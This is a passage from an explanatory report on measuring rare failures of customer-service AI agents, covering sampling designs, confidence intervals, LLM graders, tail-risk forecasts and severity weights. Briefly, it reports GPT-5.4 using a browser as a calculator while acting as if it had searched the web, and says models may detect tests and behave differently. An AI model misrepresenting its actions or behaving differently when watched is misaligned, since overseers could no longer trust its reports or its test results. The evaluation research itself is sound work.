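Complaints describe what happened after the chat ended, such as a missing bag that never came or a letter from a debt collector. When a case is escalated, an employee can look at the account and ask the customer what went wrong. If the employee must pick a reason from a fixed menu, a new problem will probably end up under "other", so a short note in their own words is more useful. Outsiders can notice harm to people who aren't customers, as schools and journalists did when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses.

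A single report from any of these sources can reveal a case type that nobody had listed. A company that hears from one fraud victim can search its logs for every chat about identity theft, whether or not the customer complained, and check in its own records whether the agent really closed the accounts. None of these sources can provide a failure rate, because customers who believe a wrong answer don't complain, and publicity can increase complaints without any change in the agent.

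### Does a long enough search always find a bad group?

Anyone who examines enough groups will find one where the agent looks terrible, even if the agent has no weak group. Suppose an agent fails 10% of cases of every kind, and a company examines 1,000 groups of 20 cases each. By chance alone, about 11 groups will contain six or more failures, a rate of at least 30%. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) gives a similar warning about small samples. Clustering by error makes the problem worse because it forms groups out of failures.

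Testing the agent on new cases removes most of these false alarms. If the company collects 20 new cases for each of the 11 groups, the chance that any group will again have six or more failures is only about 12%. A group in which the agent fails half the time would have six or more failures 98% of the time. When new cases are scarce, statistical corrections for multiple comparisons also reduce false alarms.

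Real weaknesses are also common enough to make the search worthwhile. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, even the descriptions that students based on random errors were correct 35% of the time. But this partly supports the sceptic, because if most models have several weak groups, finding one doesn't show that a particular model is unusually bad.

Staff also handle some groups of cases badly, so a company that wants to know whether the agent performs as well as its staff must compare them on the same group. Like any case type, the group must be defined by something known when the case arrives, such as whether the customer placed two orders on the same day. If staff confuse those orders as often as the agent does, the cause may be how the company displays them, and sending the cases to staff would not fix the problem.

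## Sampling and estimating failure rates in rare case types

A company that knows a case type exists still has to estimate how often its agent fails on it. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 cases a month, of which 500 involve identity theft. It fails on 40% of the identity theft cases and 4% of the rest, for a total of 4,180 failures, or 4.18% of all cases. The company doesn't know any of these rates, and its staff have time to review 1,000 cases and judge whether the agent handled each one correctly.

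If reviewers pick 1,000 cases at random, about five will involve identity theft, and the agent will have failed about two of those. Roughly one such review in seven will contain no failed identity theft cases. But the same review will usually estimate the overall failure rate to within 1.2 percentage points.

### Stratified sampling and Neyman allocation

In stratified sampling, reviewers draw a separate random sample from each case type. They might review 200 identity theft cases and 800 others, and find about 80 failures in identity theft and 32 elsewhere. Dividing all 112 failures by 1,000 would give 11.2%, which is far too high, because identity theft makes up a fifth of the review but only 0.5% of the work. To estimate the overall rate, the company has to weight each type's rate by its share of the real cases:

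0.005 × 40% + 0.995 × 4% = 4.18%

The company can divide the 1,000 reviews between the case types in many ways. Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to a 1934 paper by the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the most precise overall rate. It assigns reviews in proportion to

number of cases of the type × standard deviation of the outcome within the type

For a yes-or-no outcome with failure rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). Multiplying the number of cases by the standard deviation gives 500 × 0.490 = 245 for identity theft and 99,500 × 0.196 = 19,498 for the rest. Identity theft therefore gets 245 / 19,743 of the 1,000 reviews, or about 12.

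*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives the rule that the number of cases reviewed from each type, n, should be proportional to w × s, where w is the type's share of the work and s is its standard deviation. The variance of the overall estimate is the sum of w²s²/n over the case types, and one more review of a type lowers it by about w²s²/n². The best allocation makes this reduction equal for every type, because otherwise moving a review from a type with a smaller reduction to one with a larger reduction would lower the variance. The reductions are equal when n is proportional to w × s.

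The table compares four designs by their standard errors, in percentage points.

| Design | Identity theft cases reviewed | Error of identity theft rate | Error of overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 5 | 22 | 0.63 |
| Neyman allocation | 12 | 14 | 0.62 |
| 200 identity theft, 800 others | 200 | 3.5 | 0.69 |
| 500 identity theft, 500 others | 500 | 2.2 | 0.87 |

Neyman allocation barely improves the estimate of the overall failure rate and leaves the identity theft rate very uncertain. Reviewing 200 identity theft cases makes the identity theft estimate about four times as precise but the overall estimate slightly worse. The best sampling design for estimating the average is therefore a poor one for finding rare failures.

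Neyman allocation can be more useful when case types differ more. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found that an approximate version cut the squared error of a model's overall test score to about 84% of what random sampling gave, compared with about 91% for equal and proportional allocation. But the method needs each case type's standard deviation, which companies usually have to estimate from a small pilot. A pilot of five identity theft cases has an 8% chance of containing no failures even if the failure rate is 40%. The estimated standard deviation would then be zero, and the formula would assign no further reviews to identity theft.

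A simpler approach is to set a minimum number of reviews for each important case type and allocate the rest in proportion to each type's volume. Estimating a failure rate near 40% to within 10 points takes about 92 cases, and to within 5 points about 370. Guo and colleagues built their test sets from about 80% typical and 20% edge cases, which gave them 33 edge cases for the customer service agent. At that sample size, a failure rate of 40% would be uncertain by about 17 points either way.

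Stratified sampling also requires labelling the cases by type before drawing the sample. If a keyword search finds only 400 of the 500 identity theft cases, the estimate covers only those 400. The estimated failure rate will be too low if the agent tends to misunderstand the customers whose cases the search missed, such as those who never use the word "fraud".

If staff review all 500 cases, they know exactly how often the agent failed on identity theft that month. The table still gives a standard error of 2.2 points because next month's cases will be different. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for AI tests, between benchmark accuracy (performance on a fixed set of questions) and generalised accuracy (performance on the wider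 population of similar questions). A company deciding whether to keep using an agent usually needs generalised accuracy, which has wider error bars.

### What a few cases can show

Suppose engineers repair the agent, and reviewers then find no failures in n identity theft cases. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance is 5%, since any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. When n is large, the limit is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no complications in a series of more than 30 operations.

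It takes about 300 cases without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%. After only five such cases, the rate could still be as high as 45% by the exact formula, so the repair may have done nothing. If one case fails, the number needed rises to about 470, and if two fail, it rises to about 630. For a case type that comes up 20 times a month, collecting 300 cases takes 15 months, and the company will probably have changed the agent by then.

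The rule applies to each group separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and gender groups in drug trials. If reviewers found no failures in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, the overall failure rate would probably be below 0.3%. If only five of those cases involved identity theft, the failure rate for identity theft could still be 45%.

A result of zero also depends on how hard someone looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of medical studies to ask how thorough the detection methods were before relying on such a result. For identity theft, reviewers would have to check account records as well as transcripts.

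When a review does find failures, the usual error bars are unreliable for small samples. They use the normal approximation, which takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The table gives 95% intervals by this method and two others.

| Failures found | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 43% | 0% to 52% |
| 2 of 5 | −3% to 83% | 12% to 77% | 5% to 85% |
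| 5 of 12 | 14% to 70% | 19% to 68% | 15% to 72% |
| 80 of 200 | 33% to 47% | 33% to 47% | 33% to 47% |

With no failures in five cases, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the agent never fails. (The limits for 0 of 5 differ from the 45% above because these intervals allow for error in both directions.) Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the methods on simulated data with known success rates. Even with 100 cases, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals and consider Clopper–Pearson intervals wider than necessary, though a company making a safety claim may prefer the wider intervals. They also advise treating the subtasks of a large test separately, so having 100,000 cases overall doesn't justify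 using the normal approximation for identity theft.

### Many case types at once

Suppose the company has 40 case types and, for each one, tests whether the agent does worse than staff, at the usual 5% significance level. If the agent is equal to staff on all of them, the company can expect two false alarms. The chance of at least one is 87% if the tests are independent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 40 case types, a 5% level becomes 0.125% for each. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but detecting a given difference then takes about twice as many cases, which are hardest to collect for rare case types.

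The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict than Bonferroni and limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged case types. The company sorts the p-values, which measure how surprising each result would be if there were no difference, from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/40, the next with 2 × 0.05/40, and so on, then flags every type up to the last one below its threshold. If the three smallest p-values are 0.0005, 0.002 and 0.003 and the rest are above 0.1, this method flags three case types, while Bonferroni flags only one.

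The right correction depends on what the company does with a flagged case type. A false alarm wastes little effort if the company only reviews another hundred cases, so it may not need a correction. But if it takes the case type away from the agent, a false alarm could leave customers waiting longer for no benefit.

Partial pooling deals with small samples differently, by borrowing information from other case types. A simple version is

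estimated rate = (failures found + m × average rate) / (cases reviewed + m)

The estimate for each case type adds m imaginary cases, which fail at the average rate, to the real ones. Analysts estimate m from the data, and it is large when case types have similar failure rates. Suppose the average rate across case types is 5% and m is 20, which adds one imaginary failure. A type with no failures in five cases gets an estimate of (0 + 1) / 25 = 4%, which is more believable than 0%. Identity theft, with two failures in five cases, gets (2 + 1) / 25 = 12%, although its true rate is 40%. The 95% interval from the same model runs from 3% to 27%, which excludes the true rate. With 80 failures in 200 cases, the estimate would be 37%, because the real cases would far outnumber the imaginary ones.

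Partial pooling usually reduces the average error across case types, since most extreme results in tiny samples are luck. But it makes the estimates less accurate for the few types that really are extreme, which are the ones an evaluator of rare failures wants to find. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues for openly using prior information when no failures have occurred, because cautious upper limits can distort later decisions. That is a good argument when the information is relevant. Identity theft probably has more in common with disputed charges than with questions about opening hours, so it makes sense to pool only similar types and to publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates.

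NIST's report recommends considering generalised linear mixed models, which apply the same idea to many questions and language models at once. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary, says that these mixed models often gave narrower error bars for 22 language models on three benchmarks, but rely on more assumptions. Mixed models can also distinguish concentrated failures from scattered ones. The language models averaged roughly 83% on both the questions about simple tables and those about logical fallacies, but their failures on the table questions were more concentrated.

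A separate NIST draft proposes voluntary practices for choosing, running and reporting automated benchmarks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents the findings on agent reliability as relevant evidence. Both NIST documents mainly cover benchmarks, so companies have to adapt their advice to live cases.

### Why "no significant difference" is not parity

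Suppose a company reviews 12 identity theft cases handled by the agent and 12 handled by staff, and finds five failures by the agent and one by staff. The difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.16 by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples). This does not show that the agent performs as well as staff, because the 95% interval for the agent's failure rate relative to staff runs from 2 percentage points lower to 61 points higher.

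A company that takes a non-significant difference to mean that the agent and staff fail equally often can reach that conclusion by reviewing fewer cases. If it reviewed only three cases handled by each, the difference would not be significant even if the agent failed all three and staff failed none.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before collecting data, the company sets a margin, the largest amount by which the agent's failure rate may exceed that of staff. The agent passes only if the 95% upper confidence limit for the difference is below the margin. A small review makes passing harder because it produces a wide interval.

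If the agent and staff really have the same failure rate p, the number of cases needed from each side for an 80% chance of passing is about

12.4 × p(1 − p) / margin²

For identity theft, with p at 10%, a margin of 5 points requires about 450 cases from each side. If the company randomly sends half of its 500 monthly identity theft cases to staff, the trial takes nearly two months. A margin of 10 points requires about 110 cases from each side, while a margin of 1 point requires about 11,000, which would take nearly four years.

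The company has to set a margin for each case type. With only an overall margin of 1 point and a large enough review, an agent that matched staff on everything else could pass while failing every identity theft case. The right margin for a case type depends on how much harm its failures cause. A company that chooses the margin after seeing the results can make almost any agent pass.

To claim parity on all 40 case types, the agent must pass all 40 tests. This requires no correction for multiple comparisons, because the company can't make the claim if the agent fails any test. But if an agent that truly matches staff has an 80% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent, it will pass all 40 about once in 7,500 attempts. Companies will usually have to reserve such tests for the case types where failures matter most, and acknowledge that they haven't established parity on the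 others.

### Errors by an automatic grader

Reviewing hundreds of cases of each type takes a lot of staff time, so companies often use a language model as a grader. Guo and colleagues' system caught 89% of failing steps but also flagged 7% of the good ones. Suppose a grader of whole cases has the same error rates, and repairs have reduced the failure rate in identity theft cases to 1%. Among 500 of these cases, five are failures, and the grader catches four or five of them. It also flags about 35 of the 495 good cases. The reported failure rate is therefore 7.8%, and only about one in nine flagged cases is a real failure.

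Much smaller error rates can have the same effect when events are rarer. *The First Positive* (2022) gives the example of a medical condition that affects one person in 250,000. If a test for it gives one false positive per 13,000 healthy people, only 4.9% of positive results are correct.

The grader distorts high failure rates much less. Before the repair, when the agent failed 40% of identity theft cases, the grader would have missed 22 failures, raised 21 false alarms, and reported a rate of 39.8%. For all other cases, it would have reported 10.3% instead of 4%. The agent would have appeared about four times as likely to fail on identity theft cases as on other cases, when it was ten times as likely.

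A formula from epidemiology can correct the reported rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate)

For the repaired agent, this gives (7.82% − 7%) / (89% − 7%) = 1%. The correction is reliable only if the company knows the grader's error rates very precisely. Guo and colleagues' 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 4% to 11%. If the rate is 4%, the corrected failure rate is 4.5%, and if it is 11%, the corrected failure rate is −4%, which is impossible.

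Newer graders may make fewer errors, but a small test set still leaves their error rates uncertain. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. It wrongly judged three of 94 dissimilar pairs to be similar, a false-positive rate of about 3%, but with so few pairs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%.

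*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates in the confidence interval. It also recommends human-checking more cases of whichever kind, good or bad, adds more uncertainty. For a rare failure, that is usually the good cases, because most flagged cases are false alarms. Measuring a 7% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 10,000 human-checked good cases, so having people read all 500 identity theft cases would be far less work.

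A company may only need to know whether the failure rate is below a limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit for the grader's errors instead of correcting the estimate. With this grader, a 1% limit on the true failure rate becomes a 7.8% limit on the reported rate. An agent that never failed would have a reported rate of 7%, so the test has to detect a difference of about 0.8 percentage points.

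A grader's error rate can also differ by case type. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a grader to check whether items that language models recommended existed in a catalogue. The grader was wrong on 2.3% of items for films, 7.5% for the review site Yelp and 21.8% for Amazon products. For films, people had found only three items that were missing from the catalogue, so one of the grader's error rates was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative. Similarly, a company that measured its grader's errors mostly on ordinary cases would know little about the grader's errors on identity theft cases.

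The same problem can affect comparisons between agents and staff. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of grader error rates for two models can bias the comparison if the grader treats them differently. If an agent's polished messages fool the grader more easily than staff messages do, the grader would need separate checks on the agent's cases and the staff's.

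No correction can help if the automatic check never flags anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders. Its automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 generated test conversations, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. Someone who applied the rule of three to the gate's results would have concluded that fewer than 3% of conversations contained a failure.

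The gate's language model was only partly responsible for the missed failures. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the model wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks. Ordinary engineering can therefore fix part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues recommend using automatic graders to catch known problems that return after an update, and reserving human review for estimating how common failures are.

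### Events too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that even a very large review will probably miss them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A test of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it.

A company can write synthetic cases of a rare type, such as 300 customers whose identities have been stolen, and test the agent on all of them before it handles a real one. The results estimate how often the agent fails on such cases, and the company's records show how often the cases occur. But the invented cases may be clearer or less varied than real ones, and a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. When OpenAI's researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least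 98.9% of runs from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

Williams and colleagues made tests more realistic by using real conversations. They took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grader then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast their rates after release. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This happened 35.2 times per 100,000 replies, about 21 times the predicted 1.7.

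For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. They did better for behaviours whose rates changed a lot, which are the ones a company most needs to predict. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service, which engineers may be able to fix.

Agents are harder to simulate because they act through tools, and a test must not take real actions such as issuing refunds. To simulate coding agents used inside OpenAI, the researchers had a language model imitate the tools, with access to the original conversation, the code as it was at the time, and past tool responses. When another model tried to tell simulated runs from real ones, it picked the simulated run as real 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 was used both to imitate the tools and to judge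 the runs, so a different judge might notice more.

A more direct way to study rare failures is to make them happen more often and then correct for this, as stratified sampling does. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered language models so that they gave harmful replies more often. Suppose a particular harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000 from the original model and 1 in 10 from the altered one. Each appearance in the altered model's output then counts as a thousandth of a failure. In 500 replies it will appear about 50 times, and 50 × 0.001 / 500 gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 replies from the original model would probably not have included it.

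This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. But it needs access to the model's internal workings, and the researchers tested it on single replies from fairly small models. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could alter the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording of a request is therefore little help in predicting how the model will respond to customers who phrase it differently.

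### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

Evaluators can also extrapolate from near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by the AI company Anthropic, began with the probability p that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour. Two queries may both get safe replies when tried once, although one has a failure probability of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in a billion. The researchers converted each probability to a score, s = −log(−log p), and assumed that for the highest scores

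log(share of queries scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

After a test with 1,000 queries, about 1 new query in 1,000 should exceed the highest score in the test, and about 1 in 100 should exceed the tenth highest. The researchers fitted a straight line to the ten highest scores and extended it to estimate the score that 1 query in 100,000 would exceed. For an agent, the equivalent of p would be the share of repeated runs in which it fails a given case.

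In the main experiments, which used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. However, the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off.

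The test also favoured accurate forecasts, because Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source and forecast for at most about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. They argue that historical queries will often resemble future ones, but acknowledge that customers may start using a system in new ways.

Later tests have given mixed results. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst-case risk on unseen queries well by combining a similar forecasting approach with their more direct estimates of harm. But this was a fairly easy test, because the unseen set was only a little over twice the size of the test set and both contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

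Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested Anthropic's forecasting method on real user messages marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They attribute such errors partly to rare kinds of input missing from the test set, because the line used for the forecast then describes only the other inputs. They propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this training reduced the squared error of the forecasts by factors of 14 to 60.

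A random test set of 100 cases has a 61% chance of containing no identity theft cases, and a forecast based on such a set would extrapolate from the riskiest refunds and delivery questions. If the agent's behaviour on those cases is unrelated to its behaviour on identity theft, no statistical adjustment can recover information about identity theft from them. The method could still help to forecast very rare failures within identity theft if the company first builds a test set of identity theft cases.

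## How much weight rare cases should get

A company that knows its agent's failure rate in every case type still has to decide how much each rate should count. Suppose it is choosing between two agents for work that is 99% routine cases and 1% identity theft cases. Agent A fails on 4% of routine cases and 40% of identity theft cases. Agent B fails on 5% of both. Over 100,000 cases, A would cause 990 fewer routine failures than B and 350 more identity theft failures. The choice depends on how much those 350 failures matter compared with the 990, and more data won't settle that.

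### Two agents under five rules

The table compares the agents by five rules. A routine failure counts as 1 unit of harm and a rare failure counts as 50, an invented severity weight.

| Rule | What the company compares | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency weights | Failure rate over all cases | 4.4% | 5.0% | A |
| Expected harm | Total harm per 100 cases | 24.0 | 7.5 | B |
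| Worst-group score | Failure rate in the worst case type | 40% | 5% | B |
| Conditional value at risk | Average harm in the worst 1% of cases | 20.6 | 3.45 | B |
| Fixed limit | Whether the agent fails on more than 10% of identity theft cases | Yes | No | B |

If w is a case type's share of the work, f its failure rate and s its severity weight, the first two rules are

overall failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂

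expected harm = w₁f₁s₁ + w₂f₂s₂

Frequency weighting is therefore the same as expected harm with every severity weight set to 1. If a routine failure counts 1 and a rare one counts s, the expected harm per case is

A: 0.99 × 0.04 + 0.01 × 0.40 × s = 0.0396 + 0.004s

B: 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 0.05 × s = 0.0495 + 0.0005s

A and B do equal harm when s is 0.0099 / 0.0035, or about 2.8. B does less harm if a rare failure is worse than that.

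The worst-group score is the agent's performance on the case type where it does worst. The score doesn't depend on how common that type is or how severe its failures are.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, comes from finance. It is the average harm in a chosen share of the worst outcomes, here 1%. A's rare failures make up 0.4% of all cases, so they fill two-fifths of the worst 1%, and routine failures fill the rest:

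A: 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 1 = 20.6

B: 0.05 × 50 + 0.95 × 1 = 3.45

CVaR requires a harm score for each case but no list of case types, so it can capture a severe harm within a common type, such as a lost home loan after a routine question about a balance. The result depends on the cut-off. In the worst 5% of cases, the averages are 4.8 for A and 1.5 for B. In the worst 0.05%, both average 50, because each agent has enough rare failures to fill that share. CVaR can also rank the agents differently from expected harm. If a rare failure were only twice as bad as a routine one, A would do less harm in total but would still have the higher average in the worst 1%, at 1.4 against 1.05.

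A fixed limit is a maximum failure rate that applies however well an agent performs elsewhere. A 10% limit on identity theft failures rules out A. With a 50% limit, both agents pass, and the company could choose A for its lower overall failure rate. With a 3% limit, neither agent may handle identity theft.

### Counting every failure equally

Weighting cases by how often they occur minimises the number of customers the service fails. A customer who doesn't know what her next problem will be has a 4.4% chance of a failure with A and a 5% chance with B, so she seems to have a reason to prefer A. In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi similarly argued that someone with an equal chance of being anyone in a society would choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare.

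But that customer would also care how bad each failure was. Choosing B raises her chance of having to ask twice about a parcel by about one percentage point, and lowers her chance of having an identity theft case mishandled by about a third of a point. Many people would accept that trade. Harsanyi's argument therefore supports weighting cases by expected harm, and it supports frequency weights only when all failures are about equally bad.

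The other advantage of frequency weights is that they come from the company's logs and need no contested numbers, whereas a company that sets its own severity weights can pick ones that make its agent look good. This is a good reason to use frequency weights for late parcels and missing invoices. But using them for identity theft means counting a mishandled case as no worse than a mishandled question about a parcel, which few people would defend.

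To choose between A and B, the company only has to decide whether a rare failure is more than 2.8 times as bad as a routine one, not exactly how much worse it is. Someone who thinks it is 20 times as bad and someone who thinks it is 500 times as bad would both choose B. This break-even point rises as the case type becomes rarer. With the same failure rates, it is about 28 if identity theft makes up 0.1% of the work and about 290 if it makes up 0.01%. Disagreement about how much weight to give a failure therefore matters most for the rarest failures.

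### Setting the severity weights

Evaluators often use scales too narrow for such cases. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, weighted clinical questions from 1 to 5 by risk severity. Six language models scored 57.2% on average and did 13.3% worse in high-risk scenarios. A 1-to-5 scale is enough to reveal that drop, but if a case type makes up 0.1% of the work and the break-even point is 28, no weight on the scale could make B the better choice. A doctor who rates an error 5 probably means that it belongs in the most serious class, and may well think it hundreds of times worse than one rated 1.

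The weights also depend on whose losses they count. If a fraud victim believes an agent's wrong answer, the company loses almost nothing that month, so weights based on the company's losses would be far too low. Legal liability can shift some of the victim's loss back to the company. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 Canadian case about an Air Canada chatbot, which it says established that organisations are legally responsible for what their agents tell people.

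Governments have long put prices on harm. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public appraisal guidance* recommends cost-benefit analysis to assess how much society wants to spend on reducing deaths and other harms. It also tells decision makers to find out what worries the public and why. A company could similarly ask customers how many late answers they would accept to avoid one mishandled fraud case, although people answer such hypothetical questions inconsistently.

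Medical benchmarks show that the choice of weights can change how AI systems compare. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 67.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 66.8%, a difference well within the margin of error. But 27.0% of Claude's responses failed a safety criterion, compared with 47.5% of GPT's. The safety criteria covered unsafe advice and unsafe omissions. Anyone who gave safety failures much extra weight would have preferred Claude.

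Models with high average scores sometimes also make few dangerous errors. In *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models 54 difficult emergency cases, three times each, and used the rate of dangerous recommendations instead of the average score as a main outcome. The two models with the best averages were also the safest, with dangerous advice in 1.2% and 1.9% of responses. Among the lower-scoring models, the average was a poor guide to safety. GPT-5.1 averaged 12.9 out of 15 and DeepSeek V3.1 averaged 11.5, but their dangerous rates were 7.4% and 6.8%. Those rates come from 12 and 11 responses out of 162, so they don't establish which of the two is safer.

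### The Princeton safety score

Rabanser and colleagues had to choose among these rules when they designed their reliability score for agents. Their safety measure is a form of expected harm. A language model reads the record of each task and looks for violations of set rules. On the airline tasks, the rules covered unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, identity checks and customers' attempts to talk the agent out of its policy. A violation counts 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if medium and 1 if high. According to Princeton's description of the method, only the worst violation in each task counts. The score is

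safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity in those tasks)

An agent that breaks a rule in 2% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, therefore scores 0.99.

Rabanser and colleagues left the safety score out of their overall reliability figure. They argue that an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1% should not get a high safety score because the harm is rare. Averaging safety with consistency and the other qualities would hide such harm, so they treat safety as a hard constraint, and better results elsewhere cannot make up for violating it.

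The reasoning is sound, but the formula doesn't follow it. The agent in the paper's example would score 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99, the same as an agent with trivial violations in 4% of tasks. Keeping the score separate stops good consistency from offsetting severe violations, but within the score, a low violation rate can still offset their severity.

The same thing happens with agents A and B. If every routine failure were a low-severity violation and every rare one a high-severity violation, A would score 0.986 and B 0.987. That 0.001 gap would represent 350 more mishandled identity theft cases in every 100,000.

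The study's separate counts of violations by severity are more useful. They show that high-severity violations were rare in the newest models it tested and that wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind of violation. To apply a hard constraint, a company would also have to set a limit, such as a maximum rate of high-severity violations.

### Protecting the group that does worst

Expected harm doesn't account for who is harmed, and worst-group scoring is one way to address that. Some types of cases recur for the same people. Suppose the rare cases come from customers whose accounts are in an old format. A's better routine service then benefits other customers. If failures are independent, a customer with an old-format account has a 78% chance of at least one failure in three contacts under A, compared with 14% under B.

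The philosopher John Rawls disagreed with Harsanyi and argued that people who didn't know their place in society would choose to protect the worst-off. He was writing about a society's basic institutions, and his argument fits a shop less closely because a customer who fares badly there can often use another. It fits better when the customer has no alternative, as with a benefits agency or the bank that holds her mortgage.

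Taken literally, though, the worst-group rule leads to absurd choices. It would rank an agent that fails on 39% of cases in every group above A, which fails on 40% of cases in its worst group, even though that agent would fail 39,000 of every 100,000 customers and A would fail 4,360. It would be more sensible to give the worst group extra but limited weight, or to use the worst-group score to choose between agents with similar expected harm.

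The score is also biased when samples are small. Suppose an agent fails on exactly 5% of cases in each of 40 types. If reviewers read 100 cases of each type, the highest measured failure rate will average about 10% by chance. If they read 20 of each, it will average about 18%. An agent that handles more case types, or has had fewer reviews, will therefore tend to look worse. Scoring the worst type again on new cases corrects this.

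Very small groups can also dominate the result. A type with three cases a month will often have a failure rate of 0% or 33%, and engineers could spend months trying to lower it. Merging small types makes the score more stable but can hide a failure. If the company merged identity theft with routine cases, A's worst-group score would fall from 40% to 4.4% and A would win.

Developers can apply the same rule in training. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its average error, so rare types of case have little influence. Group distributionally robust optimisation instead aims to reduce the error in the worst group, by giving more weight during training to groups in which the model is doing badly. Agent A would then learn more from identity theft cases, but would probably do somewhat worse on routine ones. The method needs training examples that are labelled by group. It also does little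 for a model that has memorised its training examples, because the model's training error is then close to zero in every group, even if it still fails on new cases.

### Scoring the worst outcomes

CVaR doesn't always reveal much that an average hides. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three language models, two of them among the 11 tested, judged the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. *SHARP* then compared each model's average harm score with its CVaR, the average over its worst 5% of prompts (about 45).

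Abhishek and colleagues conclude that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Their main results give little support to this. Ranking the models by average harm produces the same order as ranking them by the worst 5%, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places, and their tail scores differ by only 8%. The averages also vary more in relative terms, with the highest nearly 14 times the lowest, compared with 5 times for the tail scores. The average is an adequate guide when one general tendency drives both mild and severe failures, but not for comparing A and B, because A has a specific weakness.

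CVaR also takes a lot of testing to estimate for agents. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that runs rarely reach the situations that produce the worst outcomes, such as a step where a tool has returned a wrong value. Most of the testing in complete runs therefore goes to steps that reveal little about severe failures. The proposed method starts with a small pilot, then directs further tests to the steps where uncertainty most affects the estimate.

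Each score can mislead, so evaluators can publish several. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports an agent's average score, its worst result, the average of its worst fifth of runs, and the share of runs that reach a set standard. Readers can then see whether a poor tail score comes from one bad run or from many.

### Worst-of-k scores in medicine

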